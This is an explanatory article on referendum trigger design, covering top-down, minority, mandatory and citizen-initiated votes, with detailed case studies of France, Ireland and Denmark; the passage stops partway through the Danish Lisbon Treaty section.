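# Who holds the power to trigger a referendum: mandatory, top-down and citizen-initiated designs

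## What a referendum trigger is and who can hold it

A referendum is a vote in which the whole electorate, instead of its elected representatives, answers a question about a law, a constitution or a policy. Most of the world's constitutions now provide for referendums, but they differ widely on who can trigger one. *The Global State of Direct Democracy Report 2026* (Egger and Magni-Berton, 2026) describes two votes from November 2025 that show the range. In Ecuador, President Daniel Noboa asked voters to approve four changes, including an end to the constitutional ban on foreign military bases and an assembly to write a new constitution. Voters rejected all four. In Slovenia, parliament had passed a law in July that allowed terminally ill adults to request help to die. Opponents collected 46,000 signatures, 6,000 more than they needed, and forced a binding referendum. A 53.4% majority voted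 against the law and blocked it.

The two votes differ in their trigger, the legal power or event that makes a referendum happen. Noboa held it in Ecuador, while in Slovenia any group of citizens with enough signatures could hold it. The trigger let Noboa decide whether there would be a vote, though it did not win the vote for him. In *Direct Democracy*, a guide for people who draft constitutions, Bulmer (2017) points out that whoever holds this power can influence policy just by threatening to use it, and advises against giving it to a president whose power already needs limiting. The problem is worst when the vote would concern the trigger-holder's own position. The holder is then an interested authority, meaning the government, parliament, company or AI system whose power or decision the vote would concern.

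### Four kinds of holder

In a top-down referendum, an executive or a legislative majority chooses to call the vote. Qatar's constitution, for example, lets the emir call a binding referendum at his discretion. In November 2024 he called one on amendments that replaced a partly elected Advisory Council with 45 members he chooses. Officials reported over 90% in favour but did not publish detailed counts.

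It is less obvious why a majority in a parliamentary system would call a referendum, since a majority large enough to call one can normally pass the law itself. Maija Setälä (1999), in *Referendums in Western Europe*, pointed to splits inside parties and coalitions. Labour's leaders promoted Britain's 1975 vote on staying in the European Economic Community to keep their party together, and Sweden's 1980 vote on nuclear power took an awkward subject out of electoral politics.

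A minority trigger lets a set fraction of a legislature demand a referendum against the majority's wishes. One-third of the Danish parliament can demand one on a bill that has just passed. This had happened only once, in 1963, by the time Setälä (2010) submitted *Written evidence on Referendums in the UK's Constitutional Experience* to a British parliamentary committee, but she thought the possibility alone had strengthened opposition parties. In Lithuania a quarter of the deputies is enough, and 60 of the 141 used the rule in 2024 to put dual citizenship to a vote.

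Some constitutions give a comparable power to a rival institution. Iceland's president, who does not run the government, can send a law to the voters. In Latvia, the president or one-third of parliament can suspend a new law for two months, and a referendum follows only if a tenth of the electorate then signs a petition for one.

In a mandatory referendum, the law requires a vote before a certain kind of change can take effect, most often a constitutional amendment, so nobody has to decide to call one. Bulmer reports that about half of all countries have some rule like this. In October 2025, Nauru's parliament sought to lengthen its term from three years to four, which required the support of two-thirds of voters but got 44.7%. Voters in Niue, another Pacific island state, had rejected the same extension a year earlier. Latvia also requires a vote if the president orders the dissolution of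 parliament. If voters don't confirm the order, the president leaves office.

Citizens hold the trigger where the authorities must put a matter to the vote once enough voters have signed for it. Such citizen-initiated referendums take three forms:

- A rejective referendum concerns a law that parliament has just passed, before it takes effect. The Slovenian vote was one. So was the Swiss vote of September 2025 in which a law on electronic identity survived with 50.4%.
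- An abrogative referendum would repeal all or part of a law already in force. Italy's CGIL trade union confederation gathered over four million signatures to put parts of the country's labour law to such votes in June 2025.
- A popular initiative puts to the vote a proposal that citizens themselves have written, such as the extra monthly pension payment that Swiss voters approved in March 2024.

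They also differ in the status quo (the rule that stays in force if the proposal fails). If voters reject a newly passed law, the old rule continues, whereas if they reject a repeal, the law that citizens challenged continues, along with whatever the government has built on it since.

How much power ordinary citizens have to trigger a referendum depends on how many signatures they must collect. Uruguay requires signatures from 25% of the electorate to challenge a law. California requires only a number equal to 5% of the votes cast at the last election for governor, but in a state of that size this means more than half a million signatures, which campaigns struggle to collect without paying professional canvassers. Bulmer notes that critics complain the system favours rich and well-organised interests.

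### The other powers over a referendum

The trigger is only one of several powers over a referendum, and constitutions often give the rest to somebody else.

The power most closely related to triggering a referendum is asking power, the power to write the proposal or question that voters decide on. Someone who holds both powers can choose the wording most likely to win, though opponents may then reject the result. They can also combine separate issues in one proposal. In 1961 a single French bill joined independence for Algeria to arrangements for governing it during the transition, so voters could not support independence without also supporting those arrangements. Some constitutions therefore limit each referendum to one subject, and some countries let an electoral commission check the question.

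The date matters too, because it affects who turns out and what other issues they are thinking about. Sweden's Social Democrats thought it important to hold the 1994 vote on joining the European Union two months after the parliamentary election. According to Setälä, the party's leaders feared that they could lose the election if the campaigns were simultaneous.

A citizens' request goes to a vote only if a gatekeeper (a court, commission or parliament) finds the request admissible and its signatures valid. In Italy, the Constitutional Court rules on admissibility, and the constitution bars referendums on taxes, budgets, pardons and treaties. A body that can reject signatures can block a vote just as effectively as a court that rules on admissibility.

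A quorum is the minimum turnout, or the minimum share of all registered voters backing one side, needed for a result to take effect. In August 2025, 74.2% of those who voted in a Taiwanese referendum supported keeping a nuclear power plant running, subject to safety checks. The proposal still failed because turnout was under 30% and the yes votes came to less than a quarter of eligible voters.

Referendums also differ in whether the result is legally binding. The result of a consultative referendum is not. In the Cayman Islands, a referendum is binding if a quarter of registered voters petition for it, but not if the government calls it. Setälä told the British committee that members of parliament find it very difficult to go against even an advisory result. That seems right for at least the first few years, but that reluctance can fade. Swedish voters rejected a switch to driving on the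 right in 1955, and in 1963 parliament legislated for it without holding another referendum.

Control over campaign money and information is a source of influence separate from the power to trigger a referendum. Vanuatu's first constitutional referendum, held in 2024, was mandatory, but opponents objected that the government funded only the Yes side and published the texts late. The Supreme Court dismissed their challenges. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, sets standards for campaign funding and information in its *Code of Good Practice on Referendums*.

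### How writers classify referendums

Scholars have not agreed on how to classify referendums. In *Bringing the policy in*, Silagadze and Gherghina (2019) reviewed past classifications and found schemes with four, five, six and twelve types. These schemes often reflected conditions in the writer's own country.

The political scientist David Altman, whose 2011 scheme they set out, uses four dimensions:

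- mandatory or optional, depending on whether the law requires the vote
- binding or consultative
- bottom-up or top-down, depending on whether citizens or the political establishment set it off
- proactive or reactive, depending on whether it aims to change the status quo or to keep it

Four such splits would give sixteen types. Altman has twelve, the number that results from dropping the bottom-up/top-down split for mandatory votes, where it makes little sense. The scheme describes a vote's outward features well, but it has no dimension for who wrote the text, although the proactive/reactive split comes close for votes that citizens start.

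Setälä gives authorship much more weight. Her *Kansanäänestysinstituutiot ja käsitykset demokratiasta* (1998) divided referendums by two stages, initiating the vote and setting its agenda. Her 1999 article refines this with a distinction from the Italian scholar Pier Vincenzo Uleri. The author of a proposal also introduces the vote in a law-promoting referendum, but not in a law-controlling one. An author who controls the trigger can decline to call any vote that looks like a defeat. Noboa misjudged his chances, but he was free not to call the vote. Authors cannot protect themselves this way in a law-controlling referendum, so Setälä expects parties that are used to governing to resist such votes. She cites Sweden, where constitutional committees had proposed more of them since the 1920s and the main parties repeatedly weakened the proposals.

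The Direct Democracy Navigator, an online database of around 2,000 institutions in more than 100 countries, draws a similar distinction. *How does the Navigator work?* gives the capacity to launch a vote as the main criterion. The database's descriptions of individual types treat control over the content of the vote as a separate power. In *Veto Initiative*, for instance, citizens determine the timing but have to accept the content as the authorities wrote it, while in *Citizen Initiative* they choose both. The Navigator's categories correspond roughly to Setälä's as follows.

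| Kind of vote | Who triggers it | Who writes the proposal | Navigator's name | Setälä's class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-down referendum | Executive or legislative majority | Usually the same people | Referendum | Ad hoc or optional |
| Vote under a minority trigger | Part of a legislature, or a rival institution | Usually the majority | Veto referendum | Law-controlling |
| Mandatory referendum | The law | Parliament or government | Mandatory referendum | Law-controlling |
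| Rejective referendum | Citizens | Parliament | Veto initiative | Law-controlling |
| Abrogative referendum | Citizens | Parliament wrote the law; citizens choose what to strike out | Veto initiative | Law-controlling |
| Popular initiative | Citizens | Citizens | Citizen initiative | Popular initiative |

The abrogative referendum fits the table least well. Italy sets no limit on how long after a law passes a vote to repeal it can be held, so Italians can use repeal to raise new subjects, much as they would with a popular initiative. The table also has no row for regional governments, though five Italian regional councils can together demand an abrogative vote.

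Names are a poor guide to who can trigger a referendum, because the same term is used for different designs. "Plebiscite" often means a vote that only the authorities can call, and the word has a bad reputation as a result, but in Philippine law it means the vote by which the people approve or reject an initiative on the constitution. The meaning of "optional referendum" varies even more. In Switzerland it is the citizens' right to have the final say on laws that parliament has enacted, a right that dates from 1874 according to International IDEA's *Direct Democracy*. Bulmer uses the phrase for votes that political actors, usually the government or parliament, may choose to call. The ACE Project, an online reference on elections, applies it to any vote that has to be demanded by the executive, some legislators or some citizens. The Navigator uses "veto referendum" for a vote that a minority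 within the representative system can use against the majority, while in American usage it is a vote that citizens force by petition.

### The test for each design

It is useful to ask at which points the authority with a stake in the outcome can still start, stop, delay or reshape the vote, which the formal trigger only partly determines.

A body that can call a referendum at its own discretion can often cancel it too. In July 2025 Slovenia's parliament voted 44 to 7 to cancel two consultative referendums, one on defence spending and one on NATO membership, after the governing coalition had fallen out over them. Mandatory referendums are harder to avoid, but not harder to postpone. The Marshall Islands planned a required referendum on constitutional amendments for 2023 and held it in April 2025.

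Another gap in a mandatory trigger is that it applies only to changes that parliament proposes. In Nauru, parliament could not lengthen its term without asking the voters, but the rule gave people outside parliament no way to call a vote on shortening it.

Authorities can also try to restrict the trigger itself. Egger and Magni-Berton summarise a 2025 study in which the economist John Matsusaka examined 70 years of data from American states and found that legislatures proposed four amendments restricting direct democracy for every one that expanded it.

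An independent holder of a trigger may not act independently in practice. Hug (2009), in *Some thoughts about referendums, representative democracy, and separation of powers*, compares elections to police patrols because they happen only at intervals. He compares a trigger that representatives do not fully control to a fire alarm, which its holder can pull between elections. Hug adds that this gives representatives a reason to collude with the holder to avoid a popular vote. For example, an opposition party might agree not to use its minority trigger in return for a share in some other decision. In Switzerland, sponsors have withdrawn a significant number of popular initiatives in negotiations with the federal government. In some of these cases the signatories presumably got much of what they wanted, but it is hard to tell from the outside which ones.

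## France: the president calls the vote, and citizens can only help to request one

The French constitution of 1958 lets the people exercise sovereignty through their representatives and by referendum. Referendums depend almost entirely on the president, who can put ordinary bills to a national vote under Article 11 and constitutional amendments under Article 89. In 2008, parliament amended the constitution to let voters support a request for a referendum, though the procedure came into operation only years later. Members of parliament must start the request, and none has ever led to a vote.

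### Articles 11 and 89

An Article 11 referendum needs a formal proposal, either from the government while parliament is in session or from both houses of parliament jointly. The president may then put the bill to the voters, but doesn't have to, even if both houses have asked for it. The permitted subjects are the organisation of public authorities, reforms of economic, social or environmental policy and the related public services, and treaties that would affect how French institutions work (Constitutional Council, *Décision n° 2023-4 RIP du 14 avril 2023*, 2023).

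When the government proposes a referendum, ministers make a statement in each house and a debate follows, but neither house votes. If the voters approve the bill, the president must sign it into law within 15 days.

The need for a proposal rarely restrains presidents, because they appoint the prime minister and usually lead the political camp that governs. It would matter if the president's opponents won a majority in the National Assembly and formed the government, since they could refuse to propose a vote. At other times, the president in effect decides whether to hold a referendum, because the power to propose one belongs to a friendly government.

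Amendments to the constitution follow a longer route under Article 89. Members of parliament can start one, and so can the president on the prime minister's proposal. The National Assembly and the Senate must then pass it in identical words, so either house can block it. In 1984 President François Mitterrand tried to widen the list of subjects in Article 11, but the Senate defeated the amendment by rejecting it twice.

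Once both houses have agreed, the amendment goes to a referendum. If the president initiated it, the president can instead convene the two houses as a single body, the Congress, which can adopt the text by three-fifths of the votes cast. According to Pochon's *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des lois constitutionnelles* (2026), all 25 amendments since 1958 began with the president. Only one of them, the 2000 change that cut the president's term from seven years to five, went to the voters under Article 89.

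France requires a referendum on constitutional amendments only when members of parliament propose them, and no such amendment has ever reached a referendum. Treaties admitting a new country to the European Union also require a referendum, unless three-fifths of each house vote to let the Congress decide.

### Going round parliament

France held its last national referendum on 29 May 2005, when 54.67% of voters rejected a treaty establishing a constitution for Europe. President Nicolas Sarkozy signed the Lisbon Treaty two years later without holding another referendum. Breizh-Info's *20 ans sans référendum* (2026) reports that there had still been no other national referendum by late October 2026.

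Politicians have seriously proposed new referendums, though. Marine Le Pen, the candidate of the far-right Rassemblement National in the 2027 presidential election, has pledged to amend the constitution by referendum without going through parliament. She wants to carry out her immigration policy and establish "national priority", notably in social housing. She could not be sure of an absolute majority in the National Assembly, let alone of getting the same text through both houses (LCP, *Constitution*, 2026). In September 2026 the conservative politician Bruno Retailleau also proposed a referendum, to get round a veto by the Constitutional Council (Trémolet, *Référendum sur une réfome constitutionnelle*, 2026).

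The precedent dates from 1962, when Charles de Gaulle used Article 11 to introduce direct presidential elections. Many legal scholars objected that the constitution has its own amendment procedure in Article 89. The Constitutional Council ruled that it had no jurisdiction over the law because voters had approved it, which left open whether it could stop such a vote beforehand.

The question became urgent in October 2026, when the Council's president, Richard Ferrand, said publicly that nobody could revise the constitution by referendum without parliament. Le Pen responded that he should step down, LCP's *Référendum* reported. Her allies in parliament then formally asked the Council to remove him. The Council refused on 26 October, according to RTL's *"Démission d’office" de Richard Ferrand* (2026).

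Scholars disagreed about Ferrand's conduct. David (2026), in *Marine Le Pen demande la démission de Richard Ferrand*, found several who thought he had taken sides on a legal question open for more than sixty years. Others saw the demand for his removal as an attempt to destabilise an institution that might restrain a Le Pen presidency. There seems to be wide agreement on the legal point. In November, 110 constitutional scholars declared that amending the constitution through Article 11 would be irregular. Barbarit (2026), in *Révision de la Constitution*, says their declaration was meant for every candidate tempted by the idea, including Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the left.

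Pouria Amirshahi, a Green deputy, proposed a bill to make Article 89 the only way to amend the constitution, and the National Assembly scheduled it for 3 December. It had no prospect of passing before the election. The bill would itself have to follow Article 89, so both houses would have to agree on it and then, because a member of parliament proposed it, it would go to a referendum.

### The case for leaving the choice to the president

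The usual defence of the top-down design is that it can break a deadlock. Either house can block an amendment for as long as it likes, and voters do not elect the Senate directly. Schoettl (2025) called it unimaginable that a National Assembly as fragmented as the current one would agree with the Senate on an identical text. If a president with a national mandate wants a change and parliament refuses, it is reasonable to think voters should settle the matter. De Gaulle chose Article 11 to get round this kind of opposition.

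The other argument is that a president who calls a referendum is publicly responsible for it and bears the political consequences of the result. De Gaulle resigned in 1969 after voters rejected his plans for the regions and the Senate. The organisers of a petition, by contrast, have no office to lose. Sophie Blanc, a Rassemblement National deputy, made a similar argument in February 2026, objecting that a bill to let citizens initiate constitutional amendments would replace political responsibility with a series of administrative intermediaries.

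Both arguments have some merit, but they are strongest when the vote does not concern the president's own office. The 1962 referendum changed how presidents are elected, and the one in 2000 changed how long they serve. On such questions, the president has a stake in the outcome while also deciding when to hold the vote and on what text.

Accountability is also weaker than the 1969 referendum suggests. De Gaulle chose to resign after losing it, but Article 11 did not oblige him to. Jacques Chirac lost the 2005 referendum and served the remaining two years of his term. Presidents are even harder to hold to account for referendums they never call. Voters can punish them at the next election only if they stand again, and voters will then be judging everything else they have done as well.

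### The shared initiative

A constitutional amendment of July 2008 added a second procedure to Article 11, the *référendum d'initiative partagée* or shared-initiative referendum. Parliament took another five years to pass the law that brought it into operation. The steps are as follows:

1. At least one-fifth of the members of parliament sign a bill. The two houses have 925 seats, so with no vacancies this means 185 members.
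2. The Constitutional Council has a month to check the signatures and the text. The bill must concern one of the Article 11 subjects and comply with the constitution. It cannot repeal a provision that became law less than a year earlier, or return to a subject on which voters rejected a similar bill in the previous two years.
3. One-tenth of registered voters must sign in support within nine months.
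4. Parliament then has six months to examine the bill. The president has to call a referendum only if the two houses have not both examined it by then.

The last step lets parliament cancel the vote. The wording in a Sénat (2008) table of drafts requires only that both houses have "examined" the bill, so they need not pass it or propose an alternative. A single reading in each house is enough, even if it ends in rejection. A referendum would follow if either house failed to examine the bill, which gives an opposition that controls the Senate some leverage. But a majority in both houses can always avoid a vote on its own legislation by holding a debate.

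This makes the procedure a weak minority trigger combined with a petition. Citizens cannot start it or write the text, and even millions of signatures do not guarantee a referendum.

Nobody has yet tested the final step, because only one of the six requests so far has reached the collection of signatures. In 2019, when the government was preparing to privatise Aéroports de Paris, which runs the capital's airports, opponents in parliament drafted a bill declaring the airports a national public service. The bill had 248 signatories, according to the Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2019-1 RIP du 9 mai 2019* (2019), and the Council accepted that it was a reform of economic policy. The Conseil constitutionnel (2019) also suspended parliament's examination of the bill until the collection was over, so the houses could cancel the vote only after millions of people had signed.

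The campaign needed 4,717,396 signatures between 13 June 2019 and 12 March 2020. The Conseil constitutionnel counted 1,093,030, which was 23% of the requirement and about 2.3% of registered voters.

### The pension rulings of 2023

The other five requests failed at the Council. Two concerned the 2023 pension reform, which raised the minimum retirement age from 62 to 64. The government had pushed the reform through without a final vote in the National Assembly, despite mass protests. Opponents in parliament then asked for a referendum on a bill that would forbid a retirement age above 62.

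The Council rejected the first request on 14 April 2023. It judged the bill by the law in force on 20 March, when it had received the bill. The reform had not yet become law, and the legal retirement age was still 62. The Council reasoned that a bill to keep it there would change nothing and so was not a "reform" of social policy, as Article 11 requires.

The sponsors' bill would also have set a ceiling for future parliaments, backed by a popular vote. The Council did not count this as a change either, because parliament can always amend or repeal an earlier law, including one that voters adopted in a referendum. A successful vote would therefore have put political pressure on parliament but would not have legally bound it.

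Opponents had filed a second request on 13 April, the day before that ruling. It combined the same age limit with an increase in one levy on investment income, from 9.2% to 19.2%, to help pay for pensions. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2023-5 RIP du 3 mai 2023* (2023) rejected this request too. The age limit failed for the same reason as before. The tax increase did change the law, but the Conseil found that it only brought the pension budget more money from a tax that already partly funded social security, and that this did not amount to a reform of social policy.

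In *Le Conseil constitutionnel valide l’essentiel de la réforme*, published in Revue Politique et Parlementaire, Didier Maus, a constitutional scholar who had argued for admitting the first request, called its rejection a real disappointment. He thought the case law was unsettled enough to allow a more constructive reading. The Council's reading leaves opponents of a new law in an awkward position. Before the law takes effect, a bill to preserve the existing rule is inadmissible because it changes nothing, but if they wait, they cannot seek a repeal for a year, by which time people and institutions have begun to adapt to the new rule.

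The Council had used a similar argument in October 2022 to reject a proposal for an additional tax on the exceptional profits of large companies, which it did not regard as a reform of economic policy. In April 2024 it rejected a bill restricting foreigners' access to social benefits because the restrictions were disproportionate and so unconstitutional. It has therefore rejected proposals from both the left and the right. But the president of the Republic and the presidents of the two houses choose its members, so the authorities whose laws a request would challenge also appoint the body that rules on it.

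### The demand for a citizens' referendum

The yellow vests, a protest movement that began in late 2018, wanted voters to be able to start a referendum themselves. Pochon describes this as the movement's leading demand. The French term, *référendum d'initiative citoyenne* (RIC), covers both new proposals and the repeal of existing laws. President Emmanuel Macron responded with a national debate in 2019, in which people could submit their views but could not force a vote.

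Guillaume Gouffier Valente, a deputy from Macron's party, argued against the RIC in the National Assembly's law committee in February 2026, saying it would compete with representative democracy instead of complementing it. He said that letting voters suspend a law just passed would bypass parliament and encourage demagogy. He said it would also invite disinformation on social media, including from foreign governments. But he accepted that the shared initiative was much too rigid and needed revision.

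Disinformation campaigns can also target a vote that the president calls, so the danger, though real, is not a reason to prefer a presidential trigger. The objection about bypassing parliament also applies to Article 11, perhaps more strongly, because the president can use it to obtain a law without a vote in either house.

Reformers have tried both to repair the shared initiative and to replace it. A bill from Yan Chantrel and other Socialist senators, filed on the day of the second pension ruling, would have widened the range of permitted subjects and lowered both thresholds. According to a Sénat report, it would also have required a referendum unless parliament voted the proposal down.

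The bill that Pochon presented to the law committee in February 2026 went much further. Any citizen could draft a law or a constitutional amendment, subject to review by the Council. If enough voters signed within twelve months, the president would have to hold a referendum, and parliament could not cancel it by debating the proposal. A later law would set the number of signatures. A panel of citizens chosen by lot would study the proposal and write neutral information for voters, which was Pochon's answer to the worry that referendums oversimplify complex questions. Constitutional amendments would need a majority of the votes cast and the support of at least 35% of all registered voters.

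The bill also included a rejective referendum. If 1% of registered voters signed a petition within a month of a law's final passage, the president could not sign the law until the public had voted. Pochon suggested that the pension debate would have gone differently if citizens had had powers like these. But the bill exempted social security financing laws from the rejective referendum, and the government had passed the 2023 pension reform as a law of that type. Opponents would have had to let the reform take effect and then campaign for its repeal.

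The committee approved the bill's articles with some changes, but creating a citizen trigger requires a constitutional amendment, so the National Assembly and the Senate would both have to agree to give up part of their control. The Rassemblement National opposed the bill. Its deputies proposed changing Article 89 to remove the president's option of sending a constitutional amendment to the Congress instead of a referendum. Every amendment passed by both houses would then need the voters' approval, but citizens would still have no way to propose one.

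## Ireland and Denmark: votes the constitution requires, and who decides when they are required

The French parliament approved the Lisbon Treaty without a referendum, but Ireland voted on it twice. In June 2008, 53.4% of Irish voters rejected it. The government then obtained assurances from other EU countries on taxation, neutrality and other subjects, and in a second vote in October 2009, 67.1% approved the treaty. Denmark's government held no referendum on it. The Irish and Danish constitutions both require referendums in certain cases, so in principle neither government was free to choose. But someone has to decide whether a particular treaty meets the condition for a vote, and Irish and Danish judges have differed in how closely they check the government's decision.

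### Ireland: every amendment goes to the voters

Article 46 of the Irish constitution provides only one way to amend it. A bill must begin in the Dáil, the lower house of parliament, and contain nothing besides the amendment. It goes to a referendum once both houses have passed it, or once the Dáil has overridden the upper house, the Seanad. Article 47 requires only a simple majority of the votes cast, with no quorum. Parliament could amend the text by itself only during a transitional period that ended in 1941. However large its majority, an Irish government therefore has no equivalent of the French Congress, which can approve amendments without a referendum.

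Which issues require a referendum depends on what the constitution contains. Ireland's has at various times included rules on divorce, abortion and bail, which many countries leave to ordinary law. This helps explain why Ireland has held so many referendums. In *The Crotty case and EU Treaty Referendums in Ireland*, Cahill (2023) counts forty-one since 1937, twelve of them between 2009 and 2019.

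### The Crotty case

Ireland needed a constitutional amendment to join the European Economic Community, and voters approved one in 1972. It was unclear how far their approval extended to later treaties. In 1986 the twelve member states agreed a new treaty, the Single European Act. It increased majority voting among governments, and its Title III committed them to cooperate on foreign policy.

The Irish government, led by Garret FitzGerald, intended to ratify it with an ordinary act of parliament. According to The Irish Times' *A quarter of a century of voter power*, several prominent lawyers called for a referendum, among them Mary McAleese, who later became president. FitzGerald had recently suffered two setbacks in referendums and resisted. The dispute then went through the courts:

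1. Raymond Crotty, a university lecturer, sued the government. He argued that the treaty gave European institutions powers well beyond those that voters had allowed in 1972. On 24 December 1986, a week before the treaty was due to take effect, a judge temporarily barred the government from completing ratification.
2. In February 1987 the High Court of Ireland (1987) dismissed his claim because he lacked standing, the legal right to bring a case.
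3. On 9 April the Supreme Court of Ireland (1987) accepted that he had standing. It unanimously upheld the act of parliament, which covered the changes to the Community's own treaties. Voters had agreed to join a developing organisation, the judges reasoned, so the government could accept amendments that did not alter its essential scope or objectives.
4. By three to two, the court then blocked Title III, which lay outside the Community treaties and so outside the permission of 1972. The majority held that the constitution lets the government conduct foreign policy but does not let it sign away its freedom to do so.
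5. On 26 May, voters approved an amendment that allowed the state to ratify the treaty, by 69.9%.

The court stopped ratification but did not order a referendum, so the government could still have abandoned the treaty or tried to change it. On the day of the ruling, one member of the Dáil asked for a referendum bill and another asked whether the government would renegotiate, according to the Oireachtas' *Private Notice Questions* (1987). But the treaty could not take effect anywhere until all twelve countries had ratified it, which gave the government a strong reason to hold the vote quickly. The government also kept the power to decide what to ask voters. The judges had objected only to Title III, but in the vote on the amendment, people had to accept or reject the treaty as a whole.

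The two dissenting judges thought that courts should interfere in foreign policy only if the government had clearly disregarded the constitution. This view has some merit, because an elected parliament had approved the treaty and a single citizen held it up in eleven other countries as well as his own. But such clear cases are rare. Governments are more likely to adopt a convenient reading of an uncertain rule, and courts applying the dissenters' standard would usually let that reading stand.

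The ruling's test was also uncertain. In the Dáil debate on the amendment, recorded in *Tenth Amendment of the Constitution Bill, 1987* (Dáil Éireann, 1987), one member warned that even the unanimous part of the ruling did not fully clear the treaty. Later governments have mostly avoided the risk of losing in court by holding a referendum on each major EU treaty.

Irish courts have not required a referendum every time a treaty was challenged. In 2012 Thomas Pringle, an independent member of the Dáil, argued that the treaty creating a rescue fund for the eurozone needed a referendum, and the Supreme Court disagreed. In 2022 another member, Patrick Costello, won a ruling that the government could not ratify the EU's trade agreement with Canada as Irish law stood, because the agreement created tribunals for investors. However, a majority of the judges thought parliament could solve the problem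 without a referendum by changing the law on arbitration.

### What the Irish government still controls

Article 46 of the Irish constitution requires a referendum to change the constitution but leaves the government in control of most other aspects of the vote. Any member of the Dáil can propose an amendment, but the government normally controls the majority it needs. In 2016 Josepha Madigan, a backbencher in the governing party, proposed easing the rules on divorce. The government later took up the change, and voters approved a version of it in 2019. Occasionally a government loses control of the wording. In 1983 FitzGerald's government tried to replace the text of an abortion amendment drafted by its predecessor, but the Dáil voted the replacement down.

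The Irish government controlled the wording of the two amendments it put to voters in March 2024, but it lost both votes. One amendment would have extended the constitutional protection of the family beyond marriage to "other durable relationships". The other would have replaced a passage on women's "life within the home" with a promise that the state would "strive to support" care within families. Almost all the larger parties backed both. On a turnout of 44.4%, 67.7% voted against the first and 73.9% against the second.

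A citizens' assembly had recommended a stronger duty, requiring the state to take "reasonable measures" to support care in the home and the wider community. Voters could reject the government's weaker text, but they had no way to demand a vote on the assembly's version.

The government also chose the date. It had first promised the two votes for November 2023 but held them in March 2024. It planned a referendum for June 2024 on joining the Unified Patent Court, a court shared by a group of EU countries. In April, a few weeks after the defeats, it postponed that vote, saying the public needed more time to discuss the subject.

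This kind of postponement is a fairly harmless abuse of power, because Ireland cannot join the court until voters agree, so the government was delaying its own plan. The gap in Nauru's rule is more serious, because a government can decline to introduce an amendment that would restrict its own power.

The Irish government can also hold a second referendum after losing the first, as it did over the Treaty of Lisbon and, before that, the Treaty of Nice, which 53.9% rejected in 2001 and 62.9% approved in 2002. Critics see repeat votes as a way to wear voters down, but turnout rose from about 35% to nearly 50% between the two Nice votes, so the second result arguably represented the electorate better. The power to call a repeat vote is still one-sided, because a government can use it after a No, while voters who regret a Yes have to wait for a government that agrees with them.

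Ireland has a procedure for holding a referendum on an ordinary bill, but nobody has ever used it. Under Article 27 of the *Constitution of Ireland* (1937), a majority of the Seanad and at least a third of the Dáil can ask the president not to sign a bill because it is important enough that the people should decide on it. The president can refuse. If the president agrees, either voters in a referendum or a newly elected Dáil can decide whether the bill becomes law.

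This minority trigger applies only to bills on which the Dáil has overridden the Seanad. That seldom happens, because the taoiseach (the prime minister) appoints 11 of the 60 senators and so usually has a majority there. In 2013 the government proposed to abolish the Seanad, and Article 27 with it. This meant amending the constitution, which required a referendum, and 51.7% voted against the proposal.

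### Denmark: five-sixths of parliament or a referendum

Denmark voted on the patent court ten years before Ireland's postponed referendum, and 62.5% approved. The vote took place under section 20 of the 1953 constitution. Krunke (2014) explains in *The Danish Lisbon Judgment* that before 1953 the government could enter international commitments with parliament's ordinary consent, but had to amend the constitution for commitments too far-reaching for that. Section 20 added a procedure between the two so that Denmark could join organisations with powers of their own.

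The *Constitutional Act of Denmark* (1953) allows parliament, the Folketing, to delegate powers that the constitution gives to Danish authorities. It can do this without a referendum if five-sixths of its members, 150 out of 179, vote in favour. If a bill gets an ordinary majority but fewer than 150 votes, and the government still wants it, voters decide. The bill fails only if a majority votes against it and those votes come from at least 30% of all registered voters. At a turnout of 50%, for example, opponents would need 60% of the votes. Abstention therefore helps the bill pass, unlike in Taiwan in 2025, where it helped to defeat the proposal.

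According to *Folkeafstemninger* (2017), a fact sheet from the Danish parliament (Folketinget), six bills had gone to a referendum under section 20 by early 2017. Voters rejected three of them: the Maastricht Treaty in 1992, the euro in 2000, and in 2015 a plan to let Denmark opt in to EU justice laws case by case. Governments had wanted all three, so the requirement clearly constrains them.

The Danish rule also allows the government to avoid a referendum when the parties agree with one another. In 1992, 130 members of the Folketing voted for Maastricht, and 50.7% of voters then rejected it. If another 20 members had supported the treaty, the government could have ratified it without a referendum, even if public opinion had been the same. By the following year, Denmark had negotiated exemptions from parts of the treaty, and more than 150 members were likely to support the new arrangement,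 so the rule would probably not have required a referendum. The parties had agreed to hold one anyway and used a different clause to call it, and 56.7% of voters approved.

The Danish government lacked a parliamentary majority for the Single European Act, so it held a consultative referendum in February 1986. Parliament dropped its opposition after 56.2% voted in favour. An Irish government tried to avoid a referendum on the same treaty, and each government chose the route it expected to serve it better.

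### A third of parliament can challenge a law

Section 42 of Denmark's constitution lets a minority of 60 members of the Folketing demand a referendum on a bill within three working days of its final passage, and the same 30% rule applies. The prime minister must hold the vote between 12 and 18 working days after publishing the bill, which leaves far less room to choose a convenient date than in Ireland.

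The majority in the Folketing can also avoid a referendum by withdrawing the bill within five working days of passing it. This spares the government a defeat but gives the minority what it wanted, at least until the majority tries again.

The constitution excludes many subjects from the minority's trigger. Justitsministeriet's *Svar på Spørgsmål 3* (2007), a reply from the Ministry of Justice to a parliamentary committee, quotes the clause, which exempts budgets, state loans, public salaries and pensions, taxes, citizenship, expropriation and laws that carry out existing treaty obligations. A minority therefore cannot use the trigger to stop a tax rise or to block a law that Denmark needs to comply with EU rules.

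Section 42 has been used only once, in June 1963, after the government had passed a set of laws on land. Two opposition parties, Venstre and the Conservatives, held more than a third of the seats and sent four of the laws to the voters. Danmarks Statistik's national statistical yearbook, *Statistisk Årbog 2017* (2017), lists the results, including turnout of 73.0%.

| Law | Votes against | Share of all registered voters against |
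|---|---|---|
| Acquisition of farmland | 61.6% | 44.5% |
| State smallholdings | 61.4% | 44.3% |
| Municipal right of first purchase | 60.4% | 43.7% |
| Nature conservation | 57.4% | 41.5% |

Voters rejected all four laws. No minority has tried again despite this heavy win, which fits Setälä's view that the threat itself changes how governments treat the opposition. That effect is hard to separate from a simpler explanation, that Danish governments often lack a majority and have to bargain with other parties anyway.

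### The Lisbon Treaty in Denmark

In 2004 the Ministry of Justice examined the treaty establishing a constitution for Europe and found nine areas in which Denmark would transfer new powers, so section 20 applied. In 2007 it examined the Lisbon Treaty, which replaced the earlier treaty after French voters rejected it, and found no such areas.

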